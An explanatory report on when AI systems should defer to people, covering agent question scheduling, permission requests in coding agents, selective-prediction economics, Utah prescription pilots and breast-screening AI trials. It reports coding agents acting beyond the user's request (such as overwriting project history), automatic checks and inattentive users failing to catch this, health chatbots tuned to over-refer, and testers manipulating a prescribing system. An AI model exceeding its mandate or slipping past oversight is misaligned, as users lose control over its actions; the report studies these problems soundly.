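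Every failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, because the detail may not be in the records. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain it, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance is 21%, and after four it is only 4%. An agent with nothing else to do should search until the chance is too low to justify another search, and then ask. If interrupting someone causes little disruption, it should ask at once and keep searching while it waits.

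An agent that still has other work should sometimes ask earlier than one that has none, because it can do that work while it waits for the manager, whereas searching would delay it. In one of the paper's examples, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one more unit of work, even though the agent follows the best possible policy in both cases. Asking few questions is therefore not a reliable sign of a good agent.

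With several agents, it might seem natural to give each question a priority score based on its urgency and the chance of finding the answer elsewhere. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no such score is always optimal if it looks at each task separately. Their counterexample has three purchases:

- A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period and a 75% chance that a search finds the answer.
- B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance.
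- C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the manager knows the answer.

The manager is always available, and searches and questions cost very little. The table shows the expected total cost if the manager answers A or B first and the agents then do the best they can.

| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first |
|---|---:|---:|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only A and B waiting, the manager should answer A, since it is urgent and delaying B does little harm. Once C is waiting too, the manager should answer B while A's agent searches. The search has a 75% chance of succeeding, which would leave only C for the manager. If the manager answered A first, there would be a 90% chance that both B and C still needed answers. A and B are the same in both situations, so a score based only on each task would rank them the same way in both and be wrong in one.

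Finding the best policy exactly takes too much computing when there are many tasks. Wang, Liu and Wang instead solve the problem for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. The extra cost when two tasks share the manager is the price of attention for that pair, and adding up these prices gives an estimate for the whole set. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the resulting policy cost on average only 0.07% more than the best possible one. It also beat three simple rules:

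| Simple rule | Average saving from the pairwise policy |
|---|---:|
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 30.6% |

Little of this saving comes from coordinating the agents. The pairwise policy cost only 1.1% less on average than a policy in which each agent weighs its own costs correctly and ignores the other agents. Coordination matters more when many agents share one person. In a separate simulation, its advantage over uncoordinated agents grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Someone with three or four agents would therefore gain most from agents that each decide sensibly when to search.

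The researchers also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out purchasing tasks, with a script in place of the manager. When searches were expensive, coordination saved an average of 11.2% if the manager was available a quarter of the time, and nothing if the manager was always available. The 11.2% saving varied greatly across the ten sets of tasks.

In these tests the agents recognized every successful search and rejected all 276 sets of documents that lacked the answer. The model also assumes that an agent always knows which detail is missing and never guesses it. Current language models often guess on factual questions, which is a reason to doubt that assumption, though the task is very different. An agent that guesses a plausible delivery time never submits a question, so better scheduling can't help.

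### Do people read permission requests?

Coding agents also stop when a fixed rule requires a person's approval, for example before running a command or changing a file. These requests don't depend on the model's judgement, but they protect the user only if the user reads them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission requests, and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the acceptance rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

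Careful users can have a high approval rate too. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, and warns against reading it as growing trust.

Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

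The fall from 17% to 5% fits the idea that frequent requests make approval automatic, but it doesn't prove it, because people who reach 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, still lists the idea as a hypothesis for others to test. The overall rate may also be lower than in real work, because the testers weren't using their own code and had little to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the result in support of a product that replaces most of these requests.

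Inattention greatly reduces the value of asking. Let q be the chance that an action is harmful, d the chance that the user notices, c_w the cost of the harm and c_r the cost of the request. If users never reject harmless actions, the rule for a fallible expert becomes

q × d × c_w > c_r.

When d is 13.6%, an action must be about seven times as likely to be harmful before a request is worthwhile as it would with a perfectly attentive user, for whom d is 1. When d is 5%, it must be 20 times as likely. If each request also makes the user less attentive to later ones, it has a further drawback that this formula leaves out, much as a deferred case in a queue delays the cases behind it.

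Many users turn approval requests off. Anthropic found in February that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some have probably switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, which may be a better use of their attention if they really are watching.

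People seem to pay more attention to larger requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans also give people more to disagree with, so attention may explain only part of the difference. Still, the difference supports a suggestion in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start.

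Anthropic addresses this with an automatic check, which became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. Another model reviews the riskier actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. The human takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

This check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers. It did somewhat worse on a small set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not expect the agent to overwrite the project's history.

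Outside tests suggest that such misjudgements are common. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that automatic checks in three widely used coding agents wrongly approved 54% to 93% of actions that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Some actions need less review if the user can undo them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints that let developers reverse an agent's actions, so they don't have to catch every problem in advance. In the formula above, this lowers c_w, which measures the harm, and so reduces the number of requests worth making. Checkpoints can restore edited files, but they can't recall an email or a password that the agent has already sent to someone else.

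## How often can a system defer and still be useful?

A system can defer most of its cases and still be worth having if the value of the reviews it saves exceeds the losses from its errors plus its running costs. A low error rate alone doesn't show that it is worth having, because the savings also depend on how many cases it answers. In the running example, an AI that answers all 600 cases in band A gets 1% of them wrong. An AI that answers only 300 of them and defers the day's other 700 cases has the same error rate but saves the experts half as much work.

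### Reading a risk-coverage curve

To draw a risk-coverage curve, an operator sorts past cases by the AI's confidence, from highest to lowest, and calculates the error rate on the cases answered as the AI answers a growing share of them. In the running example, selective risk stays at 1% until coverage reaches 60%. It then rises to 2% at 80% coverage, 3.7% at 92% and 6.6% at 100%.

If the confidence scores were unrelated to the AI's mistakes, the curve would be flat at 6.6%, and deferring more cases would not make the remaining answers safer.

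Some studies report individual points on the curve. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which tests systems that identify molecules, gives coverage at a target error rate. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific reasoning, gives the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage.

A single score for the whole curve is harder to interpret. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) describes the area under the curve as a standard way to compare models. This area is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that mistakes made with high confidence distort this average. Suppose the most confident of 1,000 answers is wrong. Selective risk is then 100% when the system answers only one case and at least 50% when it answers two. That one mistake adds about 0.75 percentage points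 to the average.

The paper proposes counting silent failures, meaning wrong answers the system gives instead of deferring, as a share of all cases. The same mistake then adds only 0.1 points. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the share of silent failures is

(1 − R) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²,

where a is the model's accuracy on all cases and R is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. In the running example, a is 93.4% and R is about 86%, so the average is 1.1%. Random confidence scores would give 3.3%, and a perfect ranking would give 0.2%.

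This is a fairer way to compare two models, but it still averages over coverage levels that no operator would choose. A buyer needs the error rate and coverage at the threshold the system will use.

### Where the AI breaks even

The table compares the running example's AI with perfect experts who handle every case, at a cost of 8,000 units a day. The last column gives the highest running cost per case at which the AI breaks even. It is the daily saving divided by all 1,000 cases, because the AI has to process each case before it can defer it.

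| Cases the AI keeps | Coverage | Selective risk | Daily cost | Daily saving | Highest running cost per case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | – | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of A | 30% | 1% | 5,900 | 2,100 | 2.1 |
| A | 60% | 1% | 3,800 | 4,200 | 4.2 |
| A and B | 80% | 2% | 3,200 | 4,800 | 4.8 |
| A, B and C | 92% | 3.7% | 4,040 | 3,960 | 3.96 |
| All | 100% | 6.6% | 6,600 | 1,400 | 1.4 |

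An AI that defers 70% of cases saves more than one that defers none. Raising coverage from 60% to 80% adds only 600 units of savings, so an operator who doubts the error figure for band B loses little by sending those cases to experts too.

More generally, let φ be coverage, r selective risk and u the running cost per case. The AI pays for itself when

φ × (c_r − r × c_w) > u.

The bracket is the saving on each case the AI keeps. If r is above c_r / c_w, which is 8% here, the bracket is negative and the AI isn't worthwhile at any level of coverage. If r is 1%, each case it keeps saves 7 units. If running the AI costs 1 unit per case, it breaks even at 14% coverage, so it can defer up to 86% of cases.

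Failed attempts raise the break-even point. If the AI's involvement adds 1.5 units to the cost of each deferred case, for instance because the expert has to read what it did, break-even coverage rises from 14% to 29%. A system with low coverage incurs this extra cost on nearly every case.

The comparison also depends on how accurate the experts are. The fallible experts described earlier would make 44 errors a day if they handled every case, for a total cost of 12,400 units. The best division of cases between them and the AI costs 6,040 units, so the AI saves 6,360 units, more than it saves with perfect experts.

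### What banks accepted in the 1990s

Banks faced this question when they began to automate cheque reading. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) described a neural network system that read the amounts on business and personal cheques and sent the ones it couldn't read confidently to human operators. The system was in commercial use and read several million cheques a day.

The bank's standard for an economically viable reader was modest. Lecture slides on the paper, *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, give it as 50% of cheques read correctly, 49% rejected and 1% read wrongly. The system did considerably better:

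| | Read correctly | Rejected | Read wrongly | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bank's standard | 50% | 49% | 1% | 51% | 2.0% |
| The system's result | 82% | 17% | 1% | 83% | 1.2% |

Both rows have the same 1% error figure, but clerks would have had to read 49 of every 100 cheques at the bank's standard, whereas they had to read only 17 with the actual system.

The standard also suggests roughly what the bank thought a mistake cost. A machine that just met the standard would save 51 clerk readings for every error. If it cost nothing to run and clerks never misread a cheque, it would break even when an error cost 51 times as much as a clerk's reading. The bank presumably put the cost of an error lower, since it also had to pay for the machine.

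Deferral rates are still a problem, although the tasks have become harder. In 2026, Doctronic's system in Utah sent 28% of prescription requests to a doctor, a higher share than the cheque reader rejected in the 1990s. A wrong prescription can do more harm than a misread cheque, so the higher rate doesn't mean the newer system is worse.

### Refused photographs in Thai eye clinics

The cheques that the machine rejected went to a clerk, and the customer probably never noticed, but in Thailand a rejection by Google's AI for diabetic eye disease screening could burden the patient. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). The clinics were in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

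Under the usual procedure, a nurse assessed each photograph before sending it to an ophthalmologist for review. The AI was meant to give a result immediately, but it rejected any photograph below its quality standard. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%. Many photographs came out poorly because nurses couldn't darken the room.

Patients whose photographs the AI rejected had to see a specialist, which could mean travelling to another clinic on another day. Nurses found this frustrating, especially when they could read a rejected photograph themselves and saw no sign of disease. Some spent time retaking photographs, hoping the AI would accept the new ones.

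The banks would have welcomed a deferral rate of 21%. It caused problems in Thailand because each hand-off could require a patient to travel and miss a day's work, and because the AI's quality standard didn't suit the conditions in the clinics. Making hand-offs easier for patients might have helped more than improving the model. For example, clinics could send a photograph the AI rejected to an ophthalmologist electronically, and the patient would travel only if the ophthalmologist couldn't read it either.

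A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients in the national screening programme until March 2020. The AI was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, and 31.5% of patients received a referral. The 31.5% covers patients with signs of disease, poor eyesight or photographs the AI couldn't grade, so it doesn't show how often the system failed to give an answer.

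The study also does not show how much work the AI could save, because retina specialists read every photograph too, as a safety measure. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, lists as open questions whether the AI would relieve human graders and get more patients to attend their referrals. The later study therefore gives much better evidence of the AI's accuracy than of its usefulness to a clinic.

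### Chatbots that send too many people to a doctor

A health chatbot defers when it tells someone to see a doctor. The chatbot's developer doesn't pay for the doctor's time or the patient's journey, but could face a lawsuit and bad publicity if the chatbot misses an emergency. Developers therefore have a reason to make chatbots refer too many people.

Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms to a chatbot and 20 of them urgently need care. The developer can choose a cautious setting that refers 95% of the urgent cases and 40% of the others, or a less cautious one that refers 80% of the urgent cases and 10% of the others.

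| | Cautious | Less cautious |
|---|---:|---:|
| Urgent cases referred | 19 | 16 |
| Urgent cases missed | 1 | 4 |
| Needless referrals | 392 | 98 |

The cautious setting catches three more urgent cases and sends 294 more people to a doctor needlessly, or 98 for each additional urgent case. It is the better choice if missing an urgent case is worse than 98 needless visits. That is easy to believe for a heart attack, but harder to believe for an infection if the patient would see a doctor two days later anyway.

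The two kinds of error have to be read together. A chatbot that sent all 1,000 people to a doctor would be of no use, but it would get a perfect score in an evaluation that reported only missed emergencies. If it sent nobody, it would miss every emergency and still score 98% on overall accuracy, because 98% of people would get the right advice.

People may also stop following advice that is usually unnecessary, just as users of coding agents start approving requests without reading them. If 80% of people follow the cautious chatbot's referrals, about 15 of the 20 urgent patients see a doctor. The less cautious chatbot gets the same result if 95% of people follow its referrals, with far fewer unnecessary visits. Tests on written cases can't detect this effect because they are scored as if everyone follows the advice.

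Doctronic has more reason to avoid needless hand-offs because its own doctors receive them. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If tuning removed every hand-off that physicians considered overly cautious, the deferral rate would fall from 28% to about 19%. But some of those requests probably resemble ones that do need a doctor, so the tuned system would also renew prescriptions it shouldn't.

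TechTarget reports that Utah's AI policy office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, though reducing it without making the system less safe would eventually improve access to care.

### How Utah's acne pilot loosens oversight

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. Anything else goes to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

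*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

Other accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes a post in which the company promises that two independent physicians will review each prescription in the first stage. In the third stage, it promises a review of a 10% sample each month and of every case that involves an escalation or a side effect. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Before each new stage, the system must reach 95% agreement with physicians and have caused no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing.

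Physicians save no time in the first stage, because they still review every prescription. They save little in the second, because reviewing a case afterwards probably takes about as long as reviewing it beforehand. Patients get their prescriptions sooner, but some may start the wrong treatment before a physician notices. Physicians' workload falls substantially only in the third stage, when they review about one prescription in ten plus the problem cases.

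Evidence of benefit therefore arrives slowly. After about three months of Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits. It had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

Even the length of a phase can be unclear to outsiders. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians will review Doctronic's first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, but Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample in the second phase.

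### What the reviews can detect

ASCO AI in Oncology reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. If the state applied a 95% agreement requirement to 100 cases, the sample would be too small to measure agreement precisely. The table shows how likely the system would be to pass, assuming the cases are independent.

| True rate of agreement | Chance of passing |
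|---:|---:|
| 96% | 79% |
| 93% | 29% |
| 90% | 6% |

The first stage would therefore stop most systems that are clearly too weak, but it would let through more than a quarter of those with a true rate of 93%. It would also stop about one in five systems that are as good as Nolla says its system is.

Serious harm is harder to rule out. If it occurs in a share q of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% when q exceeds about 3/n. After 100 patients without serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500, it could still be as high as 0.6%, or one patient in 167.

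Once physicians check only a sample of prescriptions, they may take a long time to notice that the system is getting worse. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong. A 10% sample would contain one of the ten wrong prescriptions on average, and about a third of the time it would contain none. Physicians would need to review roughly 800 prescriptions to have an 80% chance of noticing that the error rate had doubled to 2%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. At 100 a month, that would take eight months of the year-long pilot. Reviewing a larger sample at the start of the third stage, or after each change to the model, would help physicians notice a problem sooner.

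Weekly check-ins will reveal some problems without the sample, and patients who don't improve move to a clinician. Reviewing every reported side effect should also find harm much more efficiently than random checks. These safeguards work fairly well for acne because patients can see whether a treatment is working. They would be less useful for a drug that prevents strokes, because the harm from a wrong decision may appear years later or never be traced to it.

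Reviewers can also be wrong or disagree. Of the renewals that Doctronic's system recommended, the first physician held up 9% to ask for more information, but only 3% had the support of neither that physician nor a second one. At the running example's costs, the AI is worth using if it errs on 3% of the cases it keeps but not if it errs on 9%, so the result could depend on which figure is counted as the error rate. The 3% figure is more lenient because one physician's approval is enough, but a request for more information doesn't mean that the renewal would have harmed anyone.

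Reviewers can learn little about deliberate misuse from a random sample of ordinary patients. The Utah Department of Commerce reported that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities when they tried to manipulate Doctronic's system, although its own review found that safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users. Months of random sampling might never have revealed those vulnerabilities.

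### When a system that defers most cases is worth having

High coverage is a poor goal when errors are serious. Suppose an error in the running example cost 1,000 units instead of 100. The deferral threshold would rise to 99.2%, and even band A, where the AI is right 99% of the time, should go to the experts. If the AI could identify 60 cases on which its error rate is only 0.1%, it should keep those and defer the other 940. That would save 420 units a day, so the system would be worth running if it cost no more than 0.42 units for each of the 1,000 cases.

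A system that settles only 6% of cases can greatly reduce delays when experts are overloaded. If an expert can review 10 cases an hour and receives 9.5, each case takes an average of 120 minutes, including the wait. If an AI settled 6% of the cases, the average for the rest would fall to 56 minutes, provided that they took no longer to review than before. Nolla makes a similar argument about dermatologists, who could spend more time on possible skin cancers if an AI handled routine acne.

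An operator is more likely to defer enough cases if it has to pay for its mistakes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. By contrast, TechTarget reports that the health law scholar Michelle Mello found Doctronic's contract unclear about who is accountable when an error injures a patient.

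When errors are grave, it is hard to prove that the few cases the AI keeps are safe enough. At an error cost of 1,000 units, the AI must be wrong on fewer than 0.8% of them, and being reasonably sure of that requires about 375 checked cases with no errors. At 60 such cases a day, the check takes about a week. At an error cost of 10,000 units, the limit would be 0.08% and the check would require about 3,750 cases, or about two months. Experts would have to review all of those cases, so the AI would save no work until the check was complete.

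## How much expert work does selective AI save in breast screening?

In a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, AI cut radiologists' mammogram readings by 44%, and screening found more cancers. A radiologist still read every image. AI could save more work if radiologists skipped the images it rates as low-risk, but the evidence for skipping them is weaker, and some women object to it.

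Breast screening is a strong test of selective AI because programmes examine very large numbers of women and researchers can usually learn which of them had cancer. A woman with a suspicious mammogram is recalled for further tests, which show whether she has cancer. A cancer that screening missed often appears before the next round and is called an interval cancer. Researchers can find both the cancers confirmed after recall and the interval cancers in medical records, so they can avoid relying on reviewers' opinions of the AI. Utah's prescription pilots do rely on such opinions.

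European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, radiologists do about 2,270 second readings for each extra cancer found.

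### Four ways to divide the reading

| Workflow | Images a radiologist reads | What a disagreement or mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides whether one or two radiologists read | All | If the AI scores a cancer too low, only one radiologist has a chance to find it |
| AI replaces one of the two readers | All | When the AI and the radiologist disagree, one or more further radiologists must decide |
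| AI clears low-risk images alone | Only the rest | Nobody is there to disagree, so a missed cancer waits for symptoms or the next round |
| AI flags images that both readers cleared | All, and some of them again | Each flag costs another review and sometimes a needless recall |

The AI's coverage is above zero only in workflows where it clears images on its own. The other workflows leave every case to a human, and having the AI flag missed cancers adds work.

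### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial recruited women at four screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman's images to the usual double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

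The AI also helped radiologists find cancers. They could see the risk score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images without marks, and then the program marked suspicious areas. The researchers told them to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The counts in the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last two rows come from the trial's final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

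| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Women recalled | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |

The readings include those at consensus meetings, where two radiologists decide difficult cases together. The saving is close to the maximum for this workflow, because even if the AI had sent every image to a single radiologist, readings would have fallen by only about half.

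The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would miss more cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its goal because the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the whole interval was below that limit. It didn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers because, even with this many women, each group had fewer than 100 interval cancers.

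Of the 76 additional cancers that screening found in the AI group, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ cancers, which had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never cause harm, so finding more of them can lead to unnecessary treatment. About half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade, the kind more likely to become dangerous. False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

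The trial can't separate the effect of the triage from the effect of the scores and marks. Cutting the second reading could have caused radiologists to miss some cancers, while the marks helped them find a larger number of others. An operator who adopted only the triage might therefore get worse results than the trial did.

All the reading took place in one hospital unit with 16 radiologists. Most were very experienced, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published up to 2025, calls for a randomized trial in a second health system. Britain's National Health Service has begun recruiting for EDITH, a study that will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The study is due to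 run for three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### AI in place of one reader

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI as a replacement for one of the two readers. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of about 55,000 women. One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to Pesapane, Nicosia and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*. The AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists.

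Replacing one of two readers with AI halves the initial readings radiologists do, but they still have to settle disagreements through arbitration. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation in which Google's AI replaced the second reader in British screening and reading time fell by 32%. Arbitration probably explains part of the gap between this and half, since ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* reports that the AI slightly increased the number of cases that needed it.

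GEMINI, a British study unrelated to Google's models of that name, gives a clearer idea of how much expert work disagreements create. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*) ran a commercial AI system alongside normal double reading for 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area, then calculated what would have happened under 17 workflows.

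In the main workflow, the AI replaces the second reader only when its result matches the first reader's decision not to recall a woman. If either flags something suspicious, a second radiologist reads the images as usual. Radiologists also take another look when the AI flags a case but the usual process ends without a recall. The workflow would have raised cancer detection by 10.4% with almost no change in recalls. It would have saved 31% of readings if one radiologist settled each disputed case, 25% if two did and 19% if three did, so using three instead of one loses more than a third of the saving.

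These figures also leave out the women whose examinations the AI system rejected because they fell outside its intended use, about 10% of those it received. If two readers still read those examinations, the saving across all women would fall from 31% to about 28%.

Thresholds may also need adjusting when a system moves to a new site. The GEMINI system flagged 14.6% of women for recall, up from 13.0% in earlier tests at the same site, possibly because of a software change in the mammography machines. Google's system initially flagged too many women for recall when researchers ran it on current British cases, and they had to adjust its threshold. Until someone corrects the threshold, a system that sends too many cases to arbitration can save much less expert work than expected.

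### Images that no radiologist reads

To save much more than half of the readings, a programme has to let the AI clear some images alone. The AITIC trial tested this with 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain. Under the AI strategy, images with a Transpara score of 7 or below counted as normal without a human reading (CenterWatch, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*). Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

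The trial had a paired design, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, and wasn't randomized. Each woman's images went through both the AI strategy and standard double reading, so radiologists still read the low-risk images. The trial measured how many readings the AI strategy needed, but it didn't test relying on AI alone for those images. MASAI didn't test this either, since at least one radiologist read every image.

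*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study that followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them all. The researchers then recalculated the results as if nobody had read the tagged examinations.

The table compares this simulation with the Spanish results, which Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The first figure in each pair is for double reading without AI.

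| | Spain: AI strategy carried out | Germany: simulated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Readings saved | 63.6% | 56.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 → 7.3 | 5.7 → 6.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 48 → 55 | 38 → 33 |

Both found about one more cancer per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by about 15% in Spain and fell by 15% in the German simulation. The simulation removed the recalls that radiologists had made among images tagged normal and assumed that they would read the remaining images as before. In Spain, radiologists using the AI strategy saw only the more suspicious images, along with the AI's advice, which may have made them more likely to recall women. The AI systems and screening programmes also differed, so the change in case mix may not explain the difference in recalls. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat simulated recall rates as forecasts.

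The increase in Spain came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, the AI strategy cut readings by 65.5% while detection and recalls stayed about the same.

Other simulations estimate savings of about 70%, but some of their assumptions are generous. Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, simulated a Turkish programme in which the AI clears the lowest-risk images and one radiologist reads the rest. Readings fell from 36,842 to 11,245 (69.5%). But 18,421 of the 25,597 readings saved came from using one radiologist instead of two, and only 7,176 came from having the AI clear images.

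The simulation also counted 100 of 105 cancers as found under the new workflow. The AI had cleared the other five as low-risk, so the lone radiologist would have had to recognize all 100. In the real programme, two radiologists had found only 68 of the 105.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations. The study estimated that leaving low-risk images to the AI would cut human reading by about 70% but miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

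### What radiologists find in images the AI calls normal

PRAIM shows how many cancers a programme would miss if radiologists did not read the examinations that AI tags as normal. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the AI group, about one in 7,700. They also recalled 1,885 women whose examinations had been tagged as normal and who turned out not to have cancer, about 94 for every cancer found.

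The tag itself may have made radiologists less careful. Radiologists in the control group, whose viewer didn't show the AI's predictions, found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations the AI would have tagged as normal, or about one in 4,300. That is nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The difference is consistent with automation bias, but it is based on only 45 cancers, and radiologists chose when to use the AI.

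Radiologists in PRAIM could choose whether to use the AI viewer, and this affects all of the study's comparisons. Some used it to read the images tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest, which shifted cancers into the control group. Before correction for this, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After correction, the figures were 6.7 and 5.7, a 17.6% higher rate with AI. The recall rate was also higher with AI before correction, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4, but slightly lower after it. The result held up in many checks, though it depends much more on the statistical model than MASAI's does.

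### A second look at images already cleared

AI can also direct radiologists to cancers they would otherwise miss. PRAIM's system had a safety net that warned radiologists when they had judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal. The warning appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists changed their minds for 1,077 of them, 204 of whom had cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues believe that screening would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers. That number may be too high, because for 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and the other might have flagged some of the same cancers.

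GEMINI avoided this uncertainty by waiting until normal double reading had finished. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the radiologists had decided not to recall. Radiologists reviewed those cases again and recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. The researchers recorded how long each review took.

| Length of review | Reviews | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
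| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Radiologists could dismiss most flags quickly. In over half of the cases without a recall, an earlier mammogram showed that the suspicious area had not changed. The extra reviews raised the number of readings by 6% and recalls by 11.3%.

Based on the ranges in the table, the timed reviews took 5 to 18 hours in total, or about 0.5 to 1.7 hours per cancer. Two or three radiologists took part in each decision, so their combined working time could be up to three times as long.

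The next table compares this with other uses of radiologists' time. It uses average times of 39 seconds for images tagged as normal, from PRAIM, and 59 seconds for an ordinary second reading, which de Vries and colleagues cite.

| What radiologists read | Readings or reviews per cancer found | Hours per cancer found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images the AI tagged as normal, read twice (PRAIM) | 15,500 | 168 |
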